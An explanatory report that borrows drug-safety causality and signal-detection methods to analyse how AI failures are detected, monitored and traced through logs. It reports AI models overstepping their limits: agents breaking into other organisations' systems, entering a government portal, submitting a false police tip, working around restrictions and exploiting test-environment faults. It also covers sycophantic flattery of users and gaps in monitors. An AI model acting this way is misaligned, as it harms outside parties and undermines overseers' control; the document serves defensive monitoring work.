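A signal shows that a drug and an event occur together more often than expected, which can happen even when the drug doesn't cause the event. For example, people who take heart drugs have more heart attacks because they already have heart disease. To judge whether the drug caused the event, assessors examine individual patients' cases.

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which runs the World Health Organization's drug-monitoring programme, has a widely used scale for judging whether a drug caused an event, called the WHO-UMC categories. A case is "certain" if the timing fits, no disease or other drug could explain the event, the patient recovered plausibly after stopping the drug, and the event is specific and recognisable. If necessary, the event must also have returned when the patient took the drug again. A "probable" case requires reasonable timing, recovery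 after stopping and no likely alternative, but no second exposure. A "possible" case has reasonable timing but could have another explanation, and an "unlikely" case has poor timing and another plausible explanation. Two further categories cover cases that need more data and cases for which adequate data will never exist.

The Naranjo score, which the pharmacologist Claudio Naranjo and colleagues published in 1981, turns similar judgements into ten questions with points. A drug that scores 9 or more counts as a definite cause, 5 to 8 as a probable one, 1 to 4 as a possible one, and 0 or less as a doubtful one. The patient's rash appeared after the drug (2 points), the doctor saw it (1), earlier studies had established the same reaction (1), no other cause seems likely (2), and the rash faded when the patient stopped taking the drug (1). The total is 7, so the drug counts as a probable cause.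 If the rash comes back when the patient restarts the drug, that adds 2 points and the drug counts as a definite cause.

Stopping the drug is called dechallenge, and restarting it is called rechallenge. Together they make a small experiment on one patient in which only the drug is supposed to change. Rechallenge is more informative, because many rashes fade by themselves but fewer return just when the drug is restarted. It is also often unethical, since a doctor can't risk causing liver failure again just to confirm that the drug was responsible.

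The method hardly works for a heart attack. Stopping the drug doesn't undo the attack, restarting it would be reckless, and an elderly patient nearly always has other possible causes. Such a case might score 2 points for timing and 1 for objective evidence, and lose 1 for the other possible causes. The total of 2 rates the drug as only a "possible" cause, and each case would still get that rating even if there were a thousand like it. Establishing the cause therefore requires comparing groups of patients, ideally in a randomised trial.

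Even a "certain" verdict is closer to attribution than to explanation, because it identifies the drug as the cause without showing how the drug causes the harm or whether a related drug would do the same.

### Rofecoxib

The case of rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, shows how long it can take to establish the cause of a safety signal. Patadia and colleagues report that regulators in the United States and Europe approved the drug in 1999 and that the FDA received the results of a trial called VIGOR in June 2000. In that trial, 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller.

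Because the trial had no placebo group, the difference in heart attacks could mean either that rofecoxib caused them or that naproxen prevented them. The naproxen explanation prevailed at first, although it was implausible as a full explanation. To account for the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent four in five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. But VIGOR alone could not rule out that naproxen explained some of the difference.

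Warnings about heart attacks and strokes went onto the label in April 2002, 22 months after the FDA received the VIGOR results. In September 2004 another trial, APPROVe, found that rofecoxib increased the risk compared with a placebo after 18 months of treatment. A placebo doesn't protect the heart, so a protective effect of naproxen could not explain this result. Merck withdrew the drug that month, a little over four years after the FDA received the VIGOR results.

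Spontaneous reports did not produce a signal linking rofecoxib to heart attacks until after the drug's withdrawal. In the World Health Organization's database, the first report of a heart attack with rofecoxib as the suspected cause arrived in late 2003, and the statistics crossed the signal threshold only in the last quarter of 2004. The database eventually held 2,422 such reports, about 93% of which concerned heart attacks that happened before the withdrawal but were reported after it. Patadia and colleagues conclude that publicity drove the reporting. Before the news, a doctor whose arthritis patient had a heart attack had little reason to suspect a painkiller.

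Health records did much better. Patadia and colleagues searched European databases covering about 30 million people and found that a strong signal had appeared by the third quarter of 2000, when users of rofecoxib had 4.5 times the risk of non-users. The estimate later settled at around 2. The team suggests that such a network might have sped up the drug's removal. The records could have helped by comparing rofecoxib with no drug at all, which would have cast doubt on the naproxen explanation in 2001. They would not have revealed the problem earlier, because VIGOR had already shown the excess by June 2000 and access to the records would have taken another six to twelve months. They also could not have settled the question of cause, since the method didn't correct for other differences between users and non-users.

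The amount of harm the delay caused is still disputed. David Graham, a safety scientist at the FDA, estimated in 2004 that rofecoxib had caused about 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States between 1999 and 2003. The following year, Graham and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* that there had been 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious coronary heart disease while the drug was on the market. Merck and some of Graham's superiors contested the estimates.

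Estimates of this kind multiply the person-years of exposure, the rate of heart disease without the drug, and the proportional increase in that rate caused by the drug. In one million person-years, with a normal rate of 10 cases per thousand person-years, a 50% increase in risk adds 5,000 cases and a tripling adds 20,000. Trials and record studies of rofecoxib found different increases in risk depending on the dose and the comparison drug, so the total was necessarily uncertain even where everyone accepted that the drug caused the harm.

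### How long it usually takes

In a 2017 *JAMA* study, Downing and colleagues followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. They looked for withdrawals over safety, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US label) and official safety communications. At least one of these affected 71 drugs (32%), and the median time from approval to the first was 4.2 years. The study's abstract appears on PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*.

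For cancer drugs that the FDA approved early, on preliminary evidence, the median time to a safety action was only 2.2 years, according to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*. Of 52 such drugs, 36 had a safety action. This doesn't show that monitoring works faster for cancer drugs, because the study also counted ordinary new warnings, which Downing and colleagues left out, and because drugs approved on thin evidence have more risks left to discover.

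These times run from approval to action, so they include both the wait for a signal and the wait for a decision. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, measured the two waits separately for drugs that regulators or manufacturers had withdrawn, nearly all between 1953 and 2013. The median time was 8 years from launch to the first published report of the reaction, and 6 years from that report to the first withdrawal anywhere. For drugs launched after 1960, the medians were 4 years and 3 years.

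The first reports came sooner for more recent drugs. Some of that trend is probably real, but the sample exaggerates it because a drug launched in 2005 could be in the study only if it was withdrawn within about nine years. Recent drugs that took longer to be withdrawn are missing. More importantly, quicker reports did not lead to quicker withdrawals. Onakpoya and colleagues suggest that difficulty in assessing causes and inconsistent enforcement could explain this. If they are right, better detection alone would leave much of the delay in place.

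Less is known about how long it takes to get from a first report to a signal. Sartori, Aronson and Onakpoya (2020) noted in *Signals of adverse drug reactions communicated by pharmacovigilance stakeholders* that nobody had studied this systematically.

Regulators don't always wait until the cause is established. In 71% of the withdrawals that Onakpoya and colleagues studied, the best evidence available beforehand was case reports or something similar. Some of those cases may have included a convincing rechallenge, but few would have satisfied a statistician. Acting on such evidence protects patients if the suspicion is right and deprives them of a useful drug if it is wrong. Countries weigh these risks differently. Only 43 of the 462 drugs were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 were withdrawn in a single country. A new warning is less disruptive than a withdrawal, which is presumably why it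 is the more common response.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The case for acting early is stronger for AI in one respect. Patients may have no equally good alternative when a drug is withdrawn, but a provider that suspects a new model version is causing harm can often restore the previous version within hours, and users lose only the improvements.

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can also measure exposure by counting requests exactly, which no drug regulator can do with pills. Outsiders usually can't see those counts, so a public database of AI incidents has the same weakness as EudraVigilance. A chatbot with twice as many entries as its rival may simply have twice as many users. Publicity will also distort such a database, as it did for rofecoxib.

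Frequent updates are a more serious problem. Rofecoxib was the same molecule in 1999 and 2004, so researchers could pool five years of heart attacks. Suppose a company updates its AI system every week and sees five failures of one kind per week. Collecting 44 events, the average for continuous testing, would take about nine weeks and span nine versions. If one of those versions doubled the failure rate and the others were normal, the pooled rate would rise by only about 11%, too small an increase to detect with 44 events. A system with millions of users may produce enough events in an afternoon if the failure is common. For rare failures, somebody has to record the version with every report and decide which versions are similar enough to pool.

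When an AI agent enters a government portal without permission, that single case justifies an investigation, as a designated medical event does in drug-safety monitoring. Statistical monitoring matters more when each failure looks ordinary by itself, as with a small rise in wrong answers about drug doses.

The biggest advantage is that developers can rerun the same input. Rerunning the Medicare agent's task in a sealed environment, for example, would be a rechallenge that puts no patient at risk. A developer may get close to "certain" in a day in cases where a doctor would have to settle for "possible". The test requires the original version of the model and everything it had access to, including web pages that may since have changed. One rerun without the failure proves little, because models often respond differently to the same input. If a failure occurs once in a hundred runs, a developer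 who tries ten times has about a 90% chance of missing it.

Rerunning the model works least well when the harm develops in a person. If someone becomes dependent on a chatbot over several months, a developer can replay the model's half of the conversations but not the user's. Many such users will also have been lonely or unwell beforehand, just as many people who took rofecoxib already had a raised risk of heart disease. To find out whether the chatbot made them worse, researchers would need to compare them with similar people who didn't use it.

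## Why AI failures take hours or months to detect

Investigators can rerun a failure, or compare the people it affected with people it didn't, only after somebody suspects that something is wrong. With AI systems, that suspicion arises in one of five ways: an automatic alarm fires, a reviewer finds the failure in a sample of transcripts (the stored records of users' requests and the model's actions), staff or users complain, an outsider harmed by the failure gets in touch, or somebody searches old records. An alarm can fire within seconds, while searches of old records have found failures about seven months old.

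### Failures that produce an error code

Failures are easiest to notice when the service itself breaks. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examines 156 serious incidents at Microsoft from April to June 2025. All of them involved inference, which means running a trained model to answer customers' requests. About 60% were failures in the software that runs the model, typically because requests timed out or the machines ran out of capacity. Monitoring caught 115 incidents (74%) before any customer reported them.

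Software could detect these failures because all 156 came with an HTTP error code, the number a server sends back when it can't complete a request. In 115 cases the code was 500, which means that something went wrong on the server's side. A program can count such codes without analysing the content of the answers. Only about five of the incidents involved invalid output from a model, and those came from a misconfiguration.

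More surprisingly, alarms did not come first in the other 41. Ranganathan and colleagues describe gaps such as misconfigured alerts, thresholds that allowed too many errors, and endpoints (the addresses where customers send requests) with too little traffic to set off an alarm.

Ranganathan and colleagues define time to detection, time to diagnosis and time to mitigation, and say they analyse the median and 75th percentile of each, but they publish values only for time to mitigation, which they count from onset. A quarter of incidents took longer than about 32 hours to mitigate in April and 49 hours in May. They also say that better alerting reduced detection times, but nobody outside Microsoft can check this because confidentiality agreements keep the raw data private.

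The mitigation figures at least set an upper limit on detection time. A team can hardly fix a problem before noticing it, so the team must have detected about three-quarters of April's incidents within 32 hours. Incidents that cleared up before anyone noticed would be an exception, and in 75 of the 156 cases staff did nothing except watch. Most of the real detection times are probably much shorter.

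### Alarms that read what an agent does

An agent that does something it shouldn't may produce no error code, because the server processed the request successfully. Developers have therefore started to build alarms that examine the agent's actions.

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system that checks for incidents after each step an agent takes. Developers write rules in ordinary language, and each rule names the tool whose use activates it, describes the incident, and lists what to do about it. In one example, whenever the agent runs Python code, the system checks whether a sensitive file has ended up in an unprotected directory. If so, the agent must delete the copy and end the task. The system then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

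In tests on agents that write code, operate computers or act in a physical or simulated environment, the system detected more than 90% of incidents. When it works, time-to-detection is a single step. But somebody has to have anticipated the incident, or at least the general kind. The agent itself also judges whether the incident has occurred, which seems fine for accidents but less reassuring when the agent has a reason to overlook what it did.

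According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company uses a separate classifier, a model trained to sort actions into acceptable and suspicious, to look for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Detection and containment therefore happen almost together for the failures it recognises.

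### Reading a sample of conversations

Other failures show only when somebody reads the conversation, such as a wrong drug dose in a fluent answer. People can't read everything, so reviewers usually read a random sample. How long they wait for their first catch depends on four numbers:

- N, the number of conversations a day
- p, the share of conversations that contain the failure
- s, the share of conversations that reviewers read
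- r, the reviewers' recall, meaning the chance that they recognise the failure when they read it

A conversation leads to a catch if it contains the failure, falls into the sample and strikes the reviewer as a failure. The probability of all this is p·s·r, so one catch takes 1/(p·s·r) conversations on average. At N conversations a day,

expected wait = 1/(N·p·s·r) days

Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day and one in 100,000 goes wrong, or ten a day. If reviewers read 0.1% of conversations, they read a failed one every 100 days on average. If they recognise 80% of the failures they read, the expected time to first detection is 1/(10 × 0.001 × 0.8) = 125 days. Reading 1% of conversations would reduce this to 12.5 days.

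The actual wait can differ a lot from the average. The chance of catching nothing in the first t days is about e^(−t/125), so there is a 21% chance of a catch within 30 days and a 5% chance of waiting more than a year.

On average, about 1,250 conversations will have gone wrong by the time the first one is caught. This number is 1/(s·r), so it doesn't depend on how busy the service is or how rare the failure is, although a rarer failure takes longer to find.

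Reading 1% of conversations means reading 10,000 a day. If one person can read 200 a day, that takes 50 reviewers, while reading 0.1% takes five. An AI reviewer could read all one million, which would cut the expected wait to three hours. But if it wrongly flagged one in a thousand good conversations, someone would have to sort about 1,000 false flags a day from eight correct ones.

It is often better to have the same five people read conversations that are more likely to contain failures. Suppose a filter picks out 2% of conversations, and these contain 90% of the failures. Reviewers who read 1,000 of these a day will find their first failure after 2.8 days on average, compared with 125 days if they read at random. But whoever builds the filter needs some idea of what the failure looks like. Reviewers who read only filtered conversations will never see the failures it misses, so some of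 the reading should stay random.

Recall is the hardest of the four numbers to know, and it can be zero. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) discusses the New York lawyer who submitted a brief citing six court cases that ChatGPT had made up. The invented cases looked just like real ones. A reviewer who doesn't look up the citations cannot spot such a failure, even with a larger sample.

### Watching a rate

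Sometimes no single conversation shows the failure. If a model starts to give slightly worse advice, each answer may look acceptable while the share of users who complain goes up. Factories had the same problem when the quality of their output changed gradually. A common solution is the CUSUM ("cumulative sum") detector, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954.

Suppose 1% of conversations normally lead to a complaint, and the provider wants to know quickly if this doubles. The detector keeps a running score. After each conversation, it divides the probability of that outcome at the 2% rate by its probability at the 1% rate, and adds the natural logarithm of the result to the score. A complaint is twice as likely at the higher rate, so it adds ln 2, or about 0.693. A conversation without a complaint is slightly less likely (98% against 99%), so it subtracts about 0.010. If the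 score would fall below zero, the detector resets it to zero.

While the complaint rate is 1%, the small deductions outweigh the occasional additions and the score keeps returning to zero. Once the rate is 2%, the score tends to climb, and the alarm fires when it reaches a threshold.

A high threshold means few false alarms but a longer climb. For a given average number of conversations between false alarms, the threshold should be roughly the logarithm of that number. The average climb per conversation after the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new pattern of outcomes differs from the old one. Dividing the threshold by the climb gives the delay:

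delay ≈ ln(mean number of conversations between false alarms) ÷ Kullback–Leibler divergence

If the complaint rate rises from 1% to 2%, the divergence is 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.01) + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.99), or about 0.0039. If the provider accepts one false alarm per million conversations, the threshold is ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. The delay is 13.8/0.0039, or about 3,500 conversations. During those conversations, the provider receives about 70 complaints instead of the usual 35.

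Reducing false alarms a hundredfold, to one per 100 million conversations, lengthens the detection delay by only a third, to about 4,700 conversations. Small changes take much longer to detect. A rise from 1% to 1.1% is a tenth as large as a rise to 2%, but detecting it takes about 280,000 conversations, or 80 times as long.

How long this takes depends on traffic. A service with a million conversations a day handles 3,500 in about five minutes. A hospital's assistant with 200 conversations a day would need two and a half weeks to detect the same doubling. This is one reason endpoints with little traffic are hard to monitor, as Microsoft's engineers found.

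Real detectors will do worse than the formula suggests, because it assumes that the provider knows the normal rate, that users complain at once and that one complaint doesn't prompt another. People may complain days later, and publicity can inflate the count, as it did for rofecoxib.

The formula also assumes that the failure affects what is being measured. If it doesn't, the divergence is zero and the delay is infinite. Bajaj calls this evaluation blindness, in which a system is failing while every measurement in use looks normal. One system that Bajaj cites kept its accuracy between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while the diversity of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. A CUSUM detector on accuracy could have run for years without raising an alarm.

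### The update that users liked

A failure can even improve the measurements. Over 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed bad ideas and encouraged people who were angry or distressed. Users soon posted examples on social media, many ridiculous and some worrying.

OpenAI published its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May. By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Time-to-detection was two to three days, and the failure ended within about five days of starting.

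The standard checks before the launch had looked good. OpenAI had also run A/B tests, which give some users a new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's, and the users who got the update seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the other results were positive. It later called this the wrong decision.

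An alert based on bad ratings probably wouldn't have fired, since flattered users had little reason to give them. The complaints came from people who found the flattery annoying or alarming and said so in public. OpenAI was fortunate that the flattery was so easy to mock, because a model that agreed with users too often in subtler ways might have gone undetected for months.

Complaints work like a sample that users choose. The formula for sampled review still applies, with s·r replaced by the chance that an affected user complains to someone who can act. If there are ten failures a day and one in a hundred leads to a useful complaint, the first one arrives after ten days on average. That is much faster than reading 0.1% of conversations at random, as long as users can tell when an answer is bad.

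An organisation also has to believe the people who report a failure. Bajaj includes the case of Horizon, accounting software that the British Post Office used from 1999. It reported shortfalls that didn't exist, and the courts wrongly convicted hundreds of branch managers. Managers complained for years before the Post Office, which trusted the software, accepted that it was faulty.

It is similarly unclear when OpenAI detected its failure. If the testers' unease before the update launched counts as detection, time-to-detection is negative. Using 27 April seems fairer, because feeling that something is slightly off is not the same as recognising a failure. Still, the testers gave the earliest warning, and no automatic check gave one.

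### A false tip to the police

At 11.27pm on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. It claimed to remember seeing someone who matched a description. Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) gives the dates from the police statement. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October.

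Anthropic's time-to-detection was 72 days from the tip, and the police heard nine days later. They called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable.

The police had not noticed anything themselves. When they checked their records, they found that the tip had been labeled spam and that nobody had forwarded it to investigators, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The label kept the tip from wasting investigators' time, but it also meant that nobody in Philadelphia had a reason to complain. A detective who wasted a day on the tip might have asked where it came from, and Anthropic might have heard about it in July. The agency behind the Medicare portal also learned of its intruder from the company responsible, so outside victims can't be relied on to report these failures.

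An automatic alarm would probably not have caught the model submitting forms. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but its instructions did not rule out submitting forms. An alarm for unexpected internet access would not have gone off, because the model was supposed to be on the web. A rule against submitting forms would have worked, but anyone who had thought of that rule would presumably have put it in the instructions.

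The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds of behaviour and says that the cases found so far had "minimal real-world impact". Most were what the company calls persistence, in which a model that can't complete a task works around a restriction when it should stop. Anthropic notified the government agencies involved and said it was changing its training. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reported that the company had also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. That prevents this kind of failure in those tests whether or not anyone would have detected it.

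### Searching old transcripts

Anthropic had already spent part of the summer searching old transcripts for more serious failures. The search, described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), began with about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which the company believed its models could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, and disclosed them on 30 July.

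An AI agent had helped with that search, and it missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which had gone undetected for about seven months. Nobody had examined those transcripts, so s in the sampling formula was zero for them, and the miss was not due to low recall.

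Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, with no others as serious.

Finding all four again is encouraging, but four is a small sample. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The four were also similar, because they all came from tests that one outside partner had built, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the search would find other kinds of incidents.

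The result came out on 9 September, more than seven weeks after the false police tip. The tip does not contradict the result, because Anthropic considers the behaviour in its October report much less severe than the four break-ins. But searching hundreds of millions of transcripts for one kind of failure may leave other kinds undetected.

Such a search can also find problems before they do damage. Anthropic reports that it ran automated monitors over transcripts of its recent internal evaluations and found that models had exploited faults in the setup of their test environments. None of these cases had compromised an outside system.

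When a company finds failures by searching its records, time-to-detection depends mainly on when somebody decides to search. If the company searches every 90 days and misses nothing, failures will be 45 days old on average when it finds them. If each search has an 80% chance of finding any given failure, including one that earlier searches missed, the average rises to 67.5 days. That figure is optimistic, because a search that misses a failure once will probably miss it again unless somebody changes the method. OpenAI began its own search only after its agents had breached Hugging Face, so time-to-detection for the Medicare incident depended partly on when that breach happened.

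### How many failures are silent

Microsoft's alarms were the first to detect 74% of incidents. Bajaj's results were much worse, with 19 of 36 public incidents (53%) silent. Those incidents came from sources such as court documents, regulators' files, company reports and the press. Bajaj also made up 14 incidents based on common patterns in companies, but left them out of the main count.

| Type of failure | Public incidents | Silent | Median time to detection |
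|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as overloaded servers | 4 | 0 | 2 hours |
| Integration of the model with other software | 10 | 4 | 48 hours |
| Safety and compliance, such as invented citations | 13 | 8 | 72 hours |
| Model drift, a change in outputs without a visible update | 4 | 2 | 120 hours |
| Evaluation, where the tests or monitors are at fault | 5 | 5 | 720 hours |
| All | 36 | 19 | 72 hours |

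The order is plausible because failed servers produce errors within minutes, while a broken test can give misleading results for a month before its owners notice. It also agrees with the Microsoft study, in which nearly all the incidents would fall into the first two rows. Bajaj describes the gap between infrastructure and evaluation failures as six orders of magnitude, but the medians differ by a factor of 360.

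I would not put much weight on the 53%, however.

Bajaj's sample, like Mandiant's, leaves out many of the fastest detections, because a fault that an alarm caught in ten minutes rarely leads to a court case or a news report. It also includes Horizon, which was conventional accounting software.

Another problem is that Bajaj defines silent failures as those that came to light only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, "weeks to months later". A failure detected quickly therefore can't count as silent. The five evaluation failures also count as silent by definition. Without them, the silent share is 14 of 31, or 45%.

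The published times don't fit that definition either. If 19 of 36 incidents had taken weeks to detect, the median for all 36 would be at least a week, but it is 72 hours, so some of the incidents labelled silent must have been detected within three days. When reporting the results, Bajaj describes silent incidents as those in which no alert fired and doesn't mention lateness, which looks closer to how the labels were applied. A second expert independently labelled the type of failure in 20 incidents and agreed with Bajaj every time, but only one person judged which incidents were silent.

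The Microsoft and Bajaj figures can both be right because they describe very different sets of failures. Every failure in the Microsoft set produced an error code, while the Bajaj set contains failures that became public. Neither set can show what share of all AI failures sets off an alarm, and both leave out failures that nobody has found.

### When a gradual change began

Time-to-detection is measured from a failure's onset, which is easy to define for a false tip sent at 11.27pm, but a gradual change has no single moment of onset. Suppose a chatbot's complaint rate rises steadily from 1% to 2% over ten weeks, and the provider notices in week eight. Counting from the start of the rise, detection took eight weeks. If the provider regards anything above 1.5% as a failure, the onset was in week five and detection took three weeks. If the limit is 2%, the provider noticed two weeks before the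 failure began.

Any of these limits could be reasonable if the provider chose it beforehand. Publishing the date the rise started, where the records show it, would also help, because a generous limit can make slow detection look fast.

A CUSUM detector estimates when a change began by taking the last time its score was at zero before the alarm. This works well for a sudden jump, but for a slow rise it tends to give the date when the change became visible in the data, which may be weeks after it started.

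Slow changes can also go entirely undetected. Many teams keep updating their baseline, for instance by comparing each week with the last. In the example, the complaint rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points a week, and detecting the first such increase takes about 280,000 conversations. A service that handles far fewer conversations a week would usually absorb each increase into its baseline before the alarm fired, so the complaint rate could double without any week looking unusual. A fixed baseline from a period when the system worked well avoids this.

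Even in the GPT-4o case, where the start of the failure seems clear, the date is uncertain. On 27 April 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" for the model's sycophancy. The company's later account focuses on the update it began rolling out on 24 April. If an earlier update had already made the model more flattering, the failure began before that date and time-to-detection was longer than three days. OpenAI could check by running the same sycophancy test on each stored version of the model to see whether the score jumped in April or had been climbing for some time.

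Deployers are in a weaker position because they may not know that the model has changed. Bajaj says developers using GPT-4 through OpenAI's programming interface reported changes in its behaviour in March 2023, although OpenAI had announced no update. Bajaj puts detection at about 168 hours after the change began. Without an announcement, that start date can only be an estimate, which is probably why the figure is a round one week. A deployer who runs the same questions every day can date such a change to within a day if the questions test the behaviour that changed.

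## What must be logged to trace a failure to its source

Tracing a failure to its source depends on records that the system made before anyone knew they would matter. OpenAI could tell at once that its own agent had entered the Medicare portal because it had kept records of what its agents did.

### A refund of €240

An online shop uses an AI agent to handle returns. A software company built the agent on a model that it rents from an AI provider, and a payment company moves the money. In June, a customer returns a faulty €60 kettle from an order that also included a €180 coffee machine. The agent should refund €60 but refunds €240. The shop's accountant notices the error in August.

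At that point the fault could lie with any of the four companies. The table lists the questions an investigator would ask.

| Question | Record needed | What it shows here |
|---|---|---|
| Which model answered? | Exact model version | The same version as in April |
| What were its standing instructions? | Text of the system prompt | "Follow the shop's refund policy" |
| What did it read? | Retrieved documents, with their text | The March policy, which refunds the whole order if one item is faulty |
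| What did it find out? | Result of each tool call | Kettle €60, coffee machine €180, kettle faulty |
| What did it do? | Each tool call, with the values the agent entered | One refund request for €240 |
| Which agent was it? | Agent's identity and version | The returns agent, version 12 |
| What could it do alone? | Permissions at that moment | Refunds of up to €250 |
| Did a person agree? | Approvals, with the name, the time and what the person saw | No, because €240 was under the limit |
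| What happened at the other companies? | An identifier that all of them logged | The payment company paid €240, as requested |

In May, the shop had replaced the March policy with one that refunds only the returned item, but the agent's search index still held the old version. The agent correctly applied the withdrawn policy, so the failure came from the index.

Different records would have led the investigator to a different source. If the order lookup had returned €240 as the price of the kettle, the fault would be in the shop's database. If the agent had requested €60 and the payment company had paid €240, the agent would not be at fault. The investigator would suspect the model or its prompt only if the policy, the prices and the payment were all correct, and would then have to ask why the model chose that amount.

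A single missing record can lead an investigator to blame the wrong cause with confidence. Suppose the log contains only the name of the retrieved document, "refund-policy", and somebody refreshed the index in July, after the failure. The investigator opens the document in August, finds the correct rule and concludes that the model ignored it. The software company then rewrites prompts for weeks, although the model had correctly followed the older text. To prevent this, the log must contain the text the model received, or a version number that investigators can still use to retrieve it.

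Permissions also change, so the investigator needs the refund limit that applied in June, even if it is different by August. If the limit had been €100, a person would have had to approve the refund and might have caught the mistake. A failure can therefore have more than one source, in this case the stale index and the high limit, and the shop should probably fix both.

These records should come from the software that carries out each call, since an agent can tell a customer that it has refunded €60 after requesting €240. They should also distinguish a search that found nothing from one that failed. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu et al., 2026) describes a system for investigating faults in Meta's infrastructure that can count an empty result as evidence, but not a timeout. If the policy search had timed out, the agent might have guessed the rule, and a log that recorded only "no documents" would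 make it look as if the shop had no policy.

Even the complete table doesn't show why the index was stale. The job that refreshes it may have stopped working in May, weeks before this customer got in touch. To find out, the investigator would need a second kind of log, which records changes to the system (including scheduled changes that failed) and when they happened.

### One identifier across several companies

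The last row of the table depends on tracing, a method that engineers developed for software spread over many machines. A trace is the set of records that belong to one request. Each record, called a span, covers one operation, such as a database search, and records its start time, end time and the identifier of the operation that triggered it. When one program calls another, it passes on the trace identifier. The World Wide Web Consortium has standardised a format, called Trace Context, for passing this identifier in web requests.

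The payment company can find the refund in one search if both companies log a shared identifier. Otherwise, it has to look for payments of €240 at about the right time, which could be difficult on a busy day, especially if the two companies' clocks show different times.

However, an identifier only links records, so the shop still has to persuade the other companies to share theirs, and one of them may have deleted its part of the trace by August. The method also works only among companies that have agreed to cooperate. A public website that an agent visits as an ordinary browser would will probably not log an identifier from the agent's developer, so an agency in Services Australia's position would have had little besides its own access logs.

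### What the standards cover

The main attempt to standardise what these records contain comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines how programs report their activity. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists the fields to record when software calls an AI agent and states how strongly the project recommends each.

Only the type of operation and the name of the provider are always required. The requested model, the agent's identifier and version, the conversation identifier and the data source are required if they are available or applicable. The model that answered is a separate, recommended field. A developer can request "gpt-4" and get an answer from "gpt-4-0613". If the provider later switches to a newer version, only the recommended field will show the change.

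Logging the system prompt and the messages, which can include tool calls and their results, is opt-in. A shop that kept the default settings would know which agent handled the return but might well not know which policy the agent read. The data source field identifies a database or document collection, so it would not distinguish the March policy from its replacement.

OpenTelemetry sensibly makes these fields optional because messages are "likely to contain sensitive information". But investigators could use these fields to answer most of the questions in the table. None of the listed fields covers permissions or human approvals. A company can add its own fields, but its partners' software won't be able to interpret them.

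The conventions are also still changing. According to Greptime (2026), version 1.39 added the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools, and version 1.40 added a record for document retrieval. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June, still marks them as in development, and had made no official release from the new repository by 21 August. A company that adopts them now should record which version it used, or its logs from different years may not match.

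Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The Act specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a public place. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

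Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change that period.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force six days earlier, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

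The returns agent would almost certainly not count as high-risk, so the shop would have no duty under these articles even in 2028. Six months is also shorter than some detection times. Anthropic's fourth break-in dated from January 2026 and went undetected for about seven months. The Act would not have covered those tests, but a company that deleted its logs after six months would have lost the record of such a break-in before detecting it. A year seems a better minimum for agents that can move money or enter other organisations' systems.

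### Replaying the refund

An investigator can also use a good log to test what caused a failure. The investigator gives the same model the same prompt, messages and documents, and checks whether it requests €240 again, then replaces the March policy with the new one and repeats the test. If the model no longer requests the wrong refund, the March policy caused the error.

A replay has to use stand-in tools that return the saved results. A live order lookup would now show that the customer has already had a refund, which could change what the agent does, and a live payment tool would send the customer another €240. A deployer that rents its model also needs the provider to still offer the old version. Ghosh and colleagues point out that a replay can't recover evidence that nobody saved.

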